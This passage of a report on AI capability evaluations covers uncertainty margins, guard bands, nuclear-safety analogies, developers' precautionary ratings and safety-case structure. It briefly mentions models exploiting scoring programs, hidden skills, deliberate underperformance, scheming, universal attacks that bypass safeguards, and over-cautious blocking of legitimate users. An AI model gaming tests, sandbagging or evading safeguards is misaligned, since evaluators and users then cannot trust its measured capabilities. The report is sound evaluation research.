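u = √(u₁² + u₂²)

The developer wants an upper bound that the true horizon has a 5% chance of exceeding. For a normal distribution, that bound is 1.64 standard deviations above the estimate, according to the table in JCGM (2012), a guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a limit.

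| Step | Natural logarithm | Hours or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.693 | 2 hours |
| Correction | + 1.946 | × 7 |
| Corrected value | 2.639 | 14 hours |
| Uncertainty of the reading | 0.588 | factor of 1.8 |
| Uncertainty of the correction | 0.405 | factor of 1.5 |
| Combined uncertainty | √(0.588² + 0.405²) = 0.714 | factor of 2.0 |
| Allowance at 95% | 1.64 × 0.714 = 1.171 | × 3.2 |
| Upper bound | 3.810 | 45 hours |
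| Limit | 3.689 | 40 hours |

The raw reading is below the 40-hour limit by a factor of 20, and the corrected value is below it by a factor of almost 3. The upper bound is above the limit, so the claim fails at 95% confidence. The corrected value is 1.05 below the limit in natural logarithms, or 1.47 standard deviations, so there is still about a 93% chance that the true horizon is below the limit.

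At 90% confidence the upper bound would be 35 hours and the claim would pass. At 99% the bound would be 74 hours. The developer therefore has to choose the confidence level before it sees the result. Kaur makes a similar point about tests for harmful outputs, where a laboratory can calculate in advance what a clean result would allow it to claim.

The two uncertainties are assumed but realistic. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol implies a standard uncertainty of a factor of about 1.7. For the correction, the earlier comparison of two instruments implies a factor of about 1.2 if their errors are closely correlated and 1.7 if they are independent. The assumed factor of 1.5 lies between these.

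Independence is a stronger assumption. If the same unusual tasks made both the reading and the correction too low, the two errors would add instead of partly cancelling. With perfect correlation, the combined uncertainty is 0.993 and the upper bound rises to 71 hours. JCGM illustrates the effect with ten resistors calibrated against the same standard and connected in series. Each resistor has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and the chain has an uncertainty of 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten equally. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm. The same applies when a developer corrects ten models with one calibration, because if the factor of 7 is too small, it is too small for all ten.

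#### Bringing the bound below the limit

The developer's obvious first step in reducing the uncertainty is to add tasks, because the test suite contributes more of it than the correction does. Reducing the suite's uncertainty from a factor of 1.8 to 1.6 would lower the bound to just under 39 hours. That would take nearly 60% more tasks, provided that the new ones are as informative as the old. Alternatively, more calibration models might reduce the correction's uncertainty from a factor of 1.5 to 1.25, which would lower the bound to just over 39 hours.

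A more direct option is to run the new model itself at the large token budget. The developer would then need no correction for the cap, and if the model scored 14 hours, the suite's uncertainty alone would give a bound of 37 hours. The suite would need to contain tasks long enough to measure 14 hours. A correction makes most sense when large runs are too expensive to repeat for every model, or as a quick screen for which models need them. A result near the limit is a good reason to pay for the large run.

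### Guard bands

Instead of calculating an upper bound for every model, a developer can work backwards from the limit to the highest reading it will accept. JCGM calls the distance between the two a guard band. In logarithms, the highest acceptable corrected value is

3.689 − 1.171 = 2.518

or 12.4 hours. Dividing by 7 gives the highest acceptable raw reading, about 1 hour 46 minutes. The 2-hour reading misses it by 14 minutes.

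Without a guard band, a model with a corrected value just below 40 hours would pass despite a close to 50% chance that its true horizon is above the limit. Industry already commonly uses a stricter rule than the one in the example. The international standard ISO 14253-1 sets the default guard band at two standard uncertainties, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting an item to 2.3%. Under that rule, the developer could accept corrected values up to 9.6 hours, or raw readings up to about 1 hour 22 minutes.

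The protection also means rejecting safe models. The table compares a rule that accepts any corrected value up to 40 hours with one that accepts values only up to 12.4 hours, using the same uncertainties as before.

| True horizon | Chance of passing without a guard band | Chance of passing with one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 99.8% | 90% |
| 14 hours | 93% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 5% |
| 60 hours | 28% | 1.4% |

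A model with a true horizon of 14 hours is well within the limit but would fail more than half the time. Only a more accurate measurement reduces both kinds of error at once, because any change to the guard band reduces at most one.

The guard band goes above or below the limit depending on who has the burden of proof. JCGM gives the example of police who enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar that is uncertain by 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should wait for a reading of 107. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the model is below the limit, so the guard band lies below the limit. A regulator that had to prove the model was above the limit, at 95% confidence and with the same test, would need a corrected value of about 129 hours. Between 12.4 and 129 hours, a tenfold range, neither side could prove its claim, so the starting assumption decides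 the outcome.

#### Using what the developer already expected

JCGM also allows an assessor to combine a measurement with earlier knowledge, using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the developer expected a horizon of 10 hours before the test, give or take a factor of 1.5, because earlier models had followed a steady trend. Combining this with the measured 14 hours gives an estimate of about 11 hours and an upper bound of about 19, so the claim would pass easily.

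The calculation is valid if the expectation is sound, but the expectation gets about three quarters of the weight. The dangerous case is a model that breaks the trend, and the test would have little power to detect one. The trend may also come from earlier measurements under the same token cap, in which case the developer would be counting one biased source twice. An inability argument is safer if it passes on the measurement alone.

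A guard band also doesn't show whether 40 hours is the right limit. JCGM treats the limit as fixed, but notes that it can be hard to set in food safety and environmental protection because the consequences of a wrong decision are hard to assess. Limits on AI capabilities are hard to set for the same reason. If attackers could do serious damage with a model that handles 30-hour attacks, dangerous models would pass even a perfectly calibrated test.

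### Trip settings in nuclear plants

Engineers at nuclear plants have a similar problem when they choose the instrument reading that triggers an automatic safety system. The system has to act before the true pressure or temperature reaches a dangerous value, but the instrument has errors. The instrument engineers' society ISA (2000) records two early mistakes. Some plants set the trigger exactly at the permitted limit, with no apparent margin for error. Others set it so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift pushed the trigger point past it, and the system could no longer act.

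The first mistake is like accepting any corrected value under 40 hours, and the second is like testing a 40-hour limit with a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours.

The current American approach appears in NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which endorses a later ISA standard. Engineers combine the random errors statistically and then add the errors that are not random, with their signs. For independent random errors, the usual statistical method is the root of the sum of their squares:

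allowance = √(r₁² + r₂² + …) + b₁ + b₂ + …

Each r is a random error at the chosen confidence level, and each b is a bias. Independent random errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction, so the formula combines them under a root to allow for partial cancellation. It makes no such allowance for biases because they are present every time.

In the 40-hour example, the random part of the allowance is 1.171 and the bias is 1.946. Adding them gives 3.117, a factor of about 22.6, and 2 hours times 22.6 is again 45 hours. If the developer wrongly put the bias under the root with the random errors, the allowance would shrink to

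√(1.171² + 1.946²) = 2.271

which is a factor of 9.7. The upper bound would be 19 hours, and the claim would pass because of an arithmetical mistake.

When there are several known biases, each correction applies in full. If weak agent software lowered the reading by a further factor of 1.5, the bound would rise from 45 to 68 hours. A bias in the other direction would lower the bound, but an unjustified downward correction makes an inability claim look stronger than it is. The developer should correct downward only if it has measured the bias on the same kind of task.

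#### Corrections from only a few models

The multiplier of 1.64 assumes that the developer knows the standard deviation. A developer with little data has to estimate it, which requires a larger multiplier. JCGM describes a laboratory that tests animal products for a banned steroid and has estimated its measurement error from ten samples, for which the right multiplier is 1.83.

Three models give a far worse estimate of scatter than ten samples. The calibration line from the three-model example predicted 36 hours for a fourth model. A line has two coefficients, so three models leave only one independent piece of information about the scatter around it. The multiplier is therefore 6.3 instead of 1.64, which raises the upper bound on the prediction from 42 hours to 62. This bound still assumes that the relation stays linear beyond the strongest model measured.

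The nuclear rule is stricter still, requiring an allowance that covers 95% of all cases with 95% confidence, which engineers call the 95/95 criterion. An earlier NRC draft explains that a small sample may not represent the whole population, so engineers have to widen the estimate according to sample size. For a one-sided bound, standard tables give a multiplier of about 2.9 for ten measurements and 7.7 for three.

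The three ratios in the calibration were 4, 5 and 7. Their geometric mean is 5.2, and the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 0.28. A 95/95 bound from these three values would put the correction factor as high as 45, so the 2-hour reading could stand for 90 hours, even before its own random error. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the ratios as a random sample, although they rise with capability, but it shows that statistics from three models can establish little on their own.

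Where the data are too limited for a 95/95 estimate, NRC's guidance calls for a bounding value and a written justification. A developer could do the same by choosing a correction that it can argue is larger than any plausible one, such as a factor of 15, which would give a corrected value of 30 hours. With 15 as an upper bound, the developer would only have to allow for the suite's random error, which would raise the result to 79 hours.

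### Progress before the next test

So far the margin covers only the day of the test, but a safety case usually has to hold until the next test, and capabilities may grow in the meantime. NRC's draft applies the same reasoning to instruments. When engineers check a trigger setting, the limit on what they may accept should allow for the error they expect until the next check.

If capability doubles every d months, it grows over m months by a factor of

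2^(m/d)

If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber horizons would give a factor of 2.4, and a doubling time of three months would give 4. In the example, the corrected value grows from 14 to 39.6 hours in six months, barely below the limit, and the upper bound grows from 45 to 128 hours. To pass with both margins, a model would need a corrected value of at most 4.4 hours today, or a raw reading of about 38 minutes.

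The developer can also use the calculation to work out when it has to test again. If another model has a measured value of 1 hour and the calibration gives a factor of 5 for models at that level, its corrected value is 5 hours. With the same uncertainties, its upper bound is 16 hours. If that bound doubles every four months, it will reach 40 hours after a little more than five months. A six-month testing interval would therefore be slightly too long, but a four-month interval would be acceptable.

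The developer has to add this growth in full, just as it adds a bias. NRC recounts a debate about a similar choice. A manufacturer might state that an instrument drifts by up to 0.25% in six months, but the plant might leave it in service for 24 months. If the instrument always drifts in the same direction, the total is 1%. If each six-month drift is independent of the last, the total is the root of the sum of squares, 0.5%. AI capabilities have mostly moved in one direction, so the horizon grows by a factor of 8 over two six-month periods. Treating the two periods as independent random changes would give a factor of only about 4.3.

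A doubling time measured under a tight token budget understates this growth. On the calibration line, the large-budget reading rises as the 1.4th power of the tight-budget reading. 2.8-fold growth at the tight budget would then mean 4.3-fold growth at the large budget, and the corrected value would reach 60 hours in six months. The developer should take the growth rate and the corrected value from the same budget.

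The margin for growth depends on what the safety case covers. A four-month doubling time describes growth across successive models. If the case covers one fixed model, the margin only needs to account for better ways of using it. These can still arrive quickly, but there is no reason to expect them to follow the trend for new models. If the case also covers later versions or models still in training, the full rate is appropriate. METR took this approach when it projected its measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max six months ahead.

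Between tests, the developer can rerun an old model to check whether the instrument itself has changed. According to NRC's draft, overestimating the uncertainty is the safer mistake when engineers set a safety limit, but underestimating it is safer when they decide how much a repeated measurement may differ from the last one, because a generous tolerance would hide a fault. A developer might therefore allow a factor of 3.2 when it judges a new model, but investigate if model C's reading moves from 2 hours to 2.5.

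### What AI developers' rules require

The rules AI developers have adopted address the same two problems, test error and progress between tests, but few specify how large the margin must be.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to covering the full calculation. Companies that sign it agree to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a serious risk is acceptable. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The first is change in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment. The second is weakness in the assessment, for which the Code's examples are evaluations that fail to elicit a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The third is the chance that safeguards fail or someone gets around them.

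The Code therefore names bias from weak elicitation, and because it also mentions past accuracy, developers have a reason to keep the record of predictions that validation produces. But it sets no formula, confidence level or minimum factor. A developer could cite it to justify correcting for the token cap and requiring a 95% upper bound, or to justify simply judging a 2-hour reading to be comfortably below 40 hours. A reviewer who objected to the second approach would have to argue that the margin was not appropriate.

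Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds a safety margin into its tests. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. Below each level, DeepMind sets an alert threshold for its "early-warning evaluations". A model that crosses the threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the gap between them serves as a guard band that allows for progress between rounds. In the first version of the framework, from 2024, DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version refers to regular testing instead, and DeepMind decides where to set each alert threshold.

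In 2025 the rule led DeepMind to begin preparing a response when Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level. An alert threshold can also allow for some test error if DeepMind sets it low enough. Outsiders don't know how much of the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level DeepMind intends for error and how much for progress, so they can't tell whether a newly discovered sevenfold bias would use up the whole margin.

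Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was the most quantitative of these rules. The company planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to give warning at least a sixfold increase before the dangerous level. If effective compute had grown fourfold by the time of a test, a factor of 1.5 would remain to cover further training during the evaluation. The policy also called for tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

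To compare a sixfold margin in compute with a sixfold margin in hours, the developer would need to know how much the time horizon grows when effective compute grows sixfold, and that relation is itself uncertain. The compute buffer also covered growth between tests, and a test that underestimated capability could use up the buffer without anyone noticing. In 2024 Anthropic changed the triggers for a full assessment to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It also asked staff for informal forecasts of how much results might improve before the next round.

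The policy that took effect in February 2026 replaced those triggers with published Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to issue every three to six months. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports. The policy leaves Anthropic to argue in each report that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
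|---|---|---|
| ISO 14253-1 | Two standard uncertainties | The estimate of the uncertainty |
| Nuclear trip settings | 95% coverage at 95% confidence | The bounding value where data are thin |
| EU Code of Practice | The kinds of uncertainty to consider | The size of the margin |
| DeepMind, 2025 | An alert before the critical level | Where the alert threshold lies |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A sixfold buffer, with tests at every fourfold increase in compute | How the buffer translates into test scores |
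| Anthropic, 2026 | Regular Risk Reports | The size of the margin |

There is a reasonable case for relying on judgement. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their cyber template because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical thresholds reliably. Linking test scores to a numerical risk would imply more rigour than the field has. Their objection applies to any claim that a 40-hour horizon means a particular yearly probability of disaster. It is weaker against a calculation of whether the horizon is below 40 hours, because the developer can measure most of the inputs.

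Nuclear engineers moved from implicit margins to explicit ones. They had previously folded instrument uncertainties into the overall safety analysis, but in a companion document, ISA (2000) describes a preference for evaluating them separately. For an AI developer, the main advantage of explicit margins is that a reviewer can see which assumption decides the result. In the 40-hour example, the claim passes if the correction is uncertain by a factor of 1.25 but fails if the factor is 1.5. A reviewer who sees those two numbers knows to ask for more calibration models, but wouldn't know this from a general assurance that the margin is adequate.

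## Worst-case assumptions

To set a safety margin, the developer needs a corrected value and an estimate of its uncertainty. Without these, the developer can make a worst-case assumption, which means taking the capability to be the most dangerous value that the evidence has not excluded. If the model has reached the ceiling of the test suite, a result such as "at least 16 hours" provides no specific value to correct. If the calibration has failed validation, the developer knows that the factor of 7 is wrong but not what should replace it. Sometimes even the direction of the bias is unknown, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating.

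### Bounds from unresolved runs

Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks. It solves 30 properly, gets the answer to 20 by exploiting the scoring program, and fails 50. Nobody knows how many of the 20 it could have solved properly, but the number must lie between 0 and 20. If the 50 failures are genuine, the model's success rate is therefore between 30% and 50%. If the failures are also in doubt, perhaps because of refusals or a token cap, the upper bound is 100%. In symbols,

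s/n ≤ success rate ≤ (s + e + u)/n

where n is the number of tasks, s the proper solutions, e the exploited tasks and u the failures that nobody has shown to be genuine.

These bounds require neither a model of the bias nor an assumption that the unresolved tasks resemble the others. The range is wide, but the developer can narrow it by checking runs. If reviewers read 25 of the 50 failures, chosen at random, and find them all genuine, then at 95% confidence at most 4 of the 50 are spurious. The upper bound drops from 100% to 54%. If the claim covers similar tasks beyond these 100, random error adds about 8 points.

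The threshold determines which runs to check. If it is 70%, reading those failures is enough. If it is 40%, the developer has to close the loopholes and rerun the 20 exploited tasks, because those tasks alone keep the upper bound at 50%.

The 54% upper bound accounts only for faults that reviewers could have spotted, which doesn't include a well-hidden skill. If the developer can't rule out hidden skills, all 50 failures are unresolved again and the bound returns to 100%. A worst case always depends on what the developer has ruled out, so two developers can honestly report different worst cases for the same runs. The lower bound also holds only if none of the 30 solutions counted as proper is an undetected exploit.

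In its biological tests, OpenAI counts both refusals and answers that leave out dangerous detail as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On one set of questions, GPT-5.2-thinking gave such responses 30% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.1% of the time. The rule could therefore add up to 30 percentage points to the first model's score and almost nothing to the second's. That is safe for an inability claim, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which model knows more biology.

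### Models rated as dangerous without proof

Developers apply the same reasoning to whole models. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, where a high score shows that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated a model as if it had crossed the threshold when it did too well on the rule-out tests but no one had shown that it was dangerous.

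#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold concerned whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model above it needs a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives these results for Claude Opus 4 and its smaller sibling, Claude Sonnet 4:

| Test | Limits | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
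|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a bioweapon, score relative to a control group | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern above 80%, or 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 was inside the acceptable range in the planning trial, but the trial was small. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The control group averaged 25%, with an uncertainty of 13 points. If its true average had been 12%, the Opus 4 group's average would have been just over 5 times as high. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

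Sonnet 4 also scored too high on the virology tasks for them to rule out the danger, yet Anthropic released it under the lower standard, ASL-2. Anthropic relied on the planning trial and on outside experts who found the model similar to its predecessor, though it concedes that the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic therefore weighed the evidence as a whole, whereas a rule requiring every test to rule out the danger would have put both models under ASL-3.

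Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the many measures that this assumption triggered. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitored Opus 4's inputs and outputs and blocked help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around these safeguards. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

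Anthropic could act on this worst case because it had confidently ruled out the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. Otherwise, the worst case would have required stronger safeguards.

#### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements might together carry a model across it. This is a sound reason not to compare each model only with its predecessor, since five successive improvements of 10% compound to a gain of 61%.

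The test results were mixed. The agent scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On ten hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven experts who tried the agent without safeguards found that it could substantially help people with laboratory experience, but that it also made mistakes that could set an attacker back by months.

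In response to the rating, OpenAI monitored all the agent's traffic, banned users who sought help with biological weapons, and offered rewards to outsiders who found a way past the safeguards. It gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August 2025, again without definitive evidence.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. To reach that level, a model has to remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI used three tests and treated good results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

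The model improved most clearly on simulated network attacks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the score rose only from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gain is about three runs out of 102. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. If the consistency threshold for High lay between 87% and 90%, a difference well within random error determined whether the new model met it.

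However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set from Irregular, and OpenAI's own simulated networks had no active defenders who might notice and stop an attack. This evidence makes it doubtful that the model had reached the High level, but doesn't rule it out.

In response to the rating, OpenAI introduced automated monitoring, penalties that build up on a user's account, and identity checks for people who often make high-risk requests. According to *Cyber Safety*, the company also redirects high-risk traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2.

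### Arguments that do not depend on the reading

Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, the inability argument is gone and the safety case has to rest on safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI made three claims:

- Users cannot cause severe harm in the ways that OpenAI has identified.
- If the model does give dangerous help, OpenAI will detect it and respond in time.
- Additional security controls further reduce the risk that somebody steals a version of the model without safeguards.

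Each claim needs its own measurements. On difficult prompts written by biology experts, the agent's training alone led it to answer safely 87.9% of the time. On another difficult set, the monitoring model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. If the two fail independently, about 2% of dangerous attempts get past both. If the same prompts get past both, the share could be as high as 12%, and attackers will look for those prompts. Even at 2%, 35 independent attempts would give a user an even chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also needs to detect and ban such users.

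OpenAI also gave people without biology training two written tests on making biological agents. With the safeguarded agent, average scores went from 44.7% to 50.5% on one test and from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than a preset "large" effect and found no significant evidence that it was. That alone would not show that the effect was small, but the p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, so a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.05 and 0.01. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence against a large effect, at least on written tests.

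The search for weaknesses was less reassuring. AISI found seven universal attacks, which are methods that bypass the safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI fixed all seven, but this does not show that there were no others. FAR.AI, another outside tester, warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure.

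An argument of this kind still needs an upper limit on capability, because the safeguards have to be strong enough for the model they contain, but it does not need to establish where the model lies below that limit. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model has a further problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that the company could use a safety case for the model as part of its own, but that developers do not currently provide one.

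The same paper requires any simplification in a safety case to be "true enough" for the decision. Assuming that a model is highly capable meets this standard if any error can only lead to stronger safeguards. The assumption doesn't meet the standard if the developer also uses the model as a monitor, because it then overstates how many attacks the monitor will catch.

### The costs of caution

The most obvious drawback of worst-case assumptions is that the resulting safeguards hinder harmless users. On OpenAI's difficult test set, about 35% of what the monitoring model flagged was not dangerous. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent reported 25 cases in which it seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI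 concedes that they also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. If a model lacks the dangerous capability, such safeguards hinder its users for little benefit.

Caution can also hide the developer's real estimate. Suppose the best estimate of a model's horizon is 10 hours and depends on four independent quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If the developer sets every quantity at its own 95% upper bound, the estimate rises by a factor of about 14, to 143 hours. If the developer combines the uncertainties first and then takes one 95% bound, the estimate rises by a factor of 3.8, to 38 hours. The model fails a 40-hour limit by the first method and passes by the second. The chance that the true value exceeds 143 hours is only about one in 2,000, but the developer may still describe the first method as using 95% bounds.

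Anthropic combined several cautious assumptions when it evaluated Claude Opus 4. It gave decision-makers the best score any version of the model achieved during training, tested versions without safeguards, and chose a deliberately cautious limit for the planning trial. Each choice is defensible, but together they make it hard to tell how likely Anthropic thought it was that the released model had crossed the threshold. The company did publish most of its results for the released model separately.

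In the Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), specialists from the British nuclear industry describe excessive conservatism as relatively common. The symptoms they list include safety cases that are larger, more complex and more expensive than expected.

People can also mistake a precaution for a finding. OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high'". Anyone who later used the rating to calibrate a test would be treating an assumption as a measurement.

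A developer that has already committed to strong safeguards also has less reason to find out whether the model needs them. There is little evidence for this effect. OpenAI kept its precautionary biology rating from one model to the next, but it also kept adding harder scenarios to its cyber tests. OpenAI will still need good tests to tell whether a model has reached the level above High.

### The nuclear precedent

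American nuclear regulation shows how worst-case assumptions can change over several decades. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to cool the core before the fuel overheats. Operators must show by calculation that the fuel's metal casing would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Appendix K, an annex to the rules, originally prescribed pessimistic methods for this calculation. One method, described in NRC (1999), was to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for uncertainties such as instrument error.

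Worst-case assumptions were a reasonable starting point because engineers lacked the data and computing power to model the physics realistically (D'Auria, 2010, *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*). But a fixed allowance removes the incentive to measure more accurately. An operator who installed a meter accurate to half a per cent would still have had to assume 102%.

The regulators relaxed the rules in stages. In 1983 NRC staff proposed letting operators use statistics to justify relaxing any conservative assumption that the rules did not require. In 1988 the commission allowed realistic models, provided that operators also analysed the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. ACRS, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, noted that operators would still have to meet the same limits, including the one on temperature.

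The European Commission's research centre credits the change to research that improved knowledge of how heat and fluids behave in reactors (JRC, 2010). The change was controversial. One reviewer in the NRC record agreed that the old rule was overly conservative but called the new rule's treatment of uncertainty a "fatal flaw". In 1999 the NRC's advisers were still asking for more rigorous definitions of words such as "conservative" and "margin" (NRC, *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50*).

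Many operators stayed with the old method anyway. NRC (1988) asked for public comments on whether to phase it out, but according to another staff paper, NRC (1999), most evaluations still used it eleven years later. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* shows that the method was still in the federal rules in August 2026. This is plausibly because an operator who can pass with pessimistic assumptions gains little from paying for a better calculation. AI developers may do the same if their safeguards are cheap enough.

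Unlike the physics of a broken pipe, the bias of an AI test can change with every generation of models, so developers would have to keep repeating the research. They can still replace worst-case assumptions one at a time. Modro (2015) describes nuclear analyses that combine realistic models with some conservative assumptions. In the 40-hour example, the developer could measure the effect of the token cap and keep a worst-case assumption only for deliberate underperformance, which it can't yet measure.

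### When caution is worth its cost

Caution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the loss if it has and nobody acts, e the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and c their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

p · e · L > c

If the safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 80% of a loss of 100 units, they are worthwhile once the chance that the model's true horizon is above the 40-hour limit exceeds 1.25%. For the model whose measured horizon the developer corrected from 2 hours to 14 hours, that chance was about 7%, so the developer should add the safeguards at these costs.

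The argument for worst-case assumptions is stronger when underestimating a model could lead to irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen or the theft of model weights. A developer who overestimates a model can remove the unnecessary safeguards later, as Anthropic reserved the right to do. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence.

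But if L is large enough, this argument justifies almost any safeguard against almost any possibility. The developer needs at least a rough estimate of p to know where to stop, and a worst-case assumption doesn't supply one.

Ryan Greenblatt, first author of the 2024 study of password-locked models, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases for much stronger AI. Such a case might show, for example, that a company's total contribution to existential risk is below 0.25%. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he puts their chance of managing this below 20%. One obstacle is scheming, which he might still consider 3% likely even if the evidence looked very favourable. The company would then need further evidence to reduce the risk about twelvefold. He doesn't expect any company that can't make the case to stop development on its own, since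 its competitors would continue. He also thinks the more responsible companies often shouldn't stop.

The three precautionary ratings don't refute Greenblatt, because in each case the developer had safeguards available and could still release the model. They don't show what a company would do if the worst case called for safeguards it didn't have. Greenblatt therefore sees more value in tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, or show which safeguards work best, than in tests that are useful only in a safety case. A developer will find it harder to persuade a government or a competitor to slow down if it can say only that it hasn't ruled out a danger.

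## Stating the bias in the safety case and reviewing it

A correction, margin or worst-case assumption influences a decision only if it is in the argument that the decision-makers read. The developer therefore has to write down which claim depends on the bias, what would make that claim false, and who must respond if it turns out to be false. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues shows where in a safety case this belongs.

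### From a risk to a test result

The template uses a common notation for safety cases called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). Claims are statements about the system, and evidence is whatever directly supports them, such as test results, logs or expert opinion. Arguments break a broad claim into narrower ones. Some use decomposition, which splits a claim into its parts. Others use substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to test. Each argument relies on an assumption, which the developer states as a side-claim. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim or its evidence might fail.

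The template's argument runs from the risk down to the test in four steps:

1. The claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk splits into one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for these the developer relies on monitoring, a protocol for revising the case and evidence that it would respond effectively.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer describes the easiest ways to cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. If the system can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones.
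3. The developer substitutes hacking exercises for the real attacks. The side-claim is that the exercises represent those attacks well, which expert opinion or baseline experiments can support.
4. The developer tests the model on the exercises. Here the side-claim is that the evaluation is good enough to show inability, for instance because it followed best practice.

The bias from a token cap enters at step 4. The 2-hour result supports the claim that the model did not solve these exercises in our test, but not the claim that it cannot solve them. One of the template's examples of a specific, testable claim is that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. Because that claim is only about the score, a developer could prove it with a badly biased test.

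Because of Step 2, if the test wrongly clears the model on the easiest attacks, the developer will also assume that the model is safe on the harder ones.

### The bias as a set of claims

Suppose the developer in the 40-hour example has added about 60% more tasks to its hacking suite. The uncertainty of the reading has fallen to a factor of 1.6, and the 95% upper bound is now just under 39 hours. The developer wants to claim that the model's true 50% horizon on such exercises is below 40 hours, without safeguards and with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. That claim rests on four others:

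| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: the horizon is 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens, uncertain by a factor of 1.6 | Run logs and a random sample of transcripts | Refusals, scoring faults or undetected cheating distorted the result | Head of evaluations |
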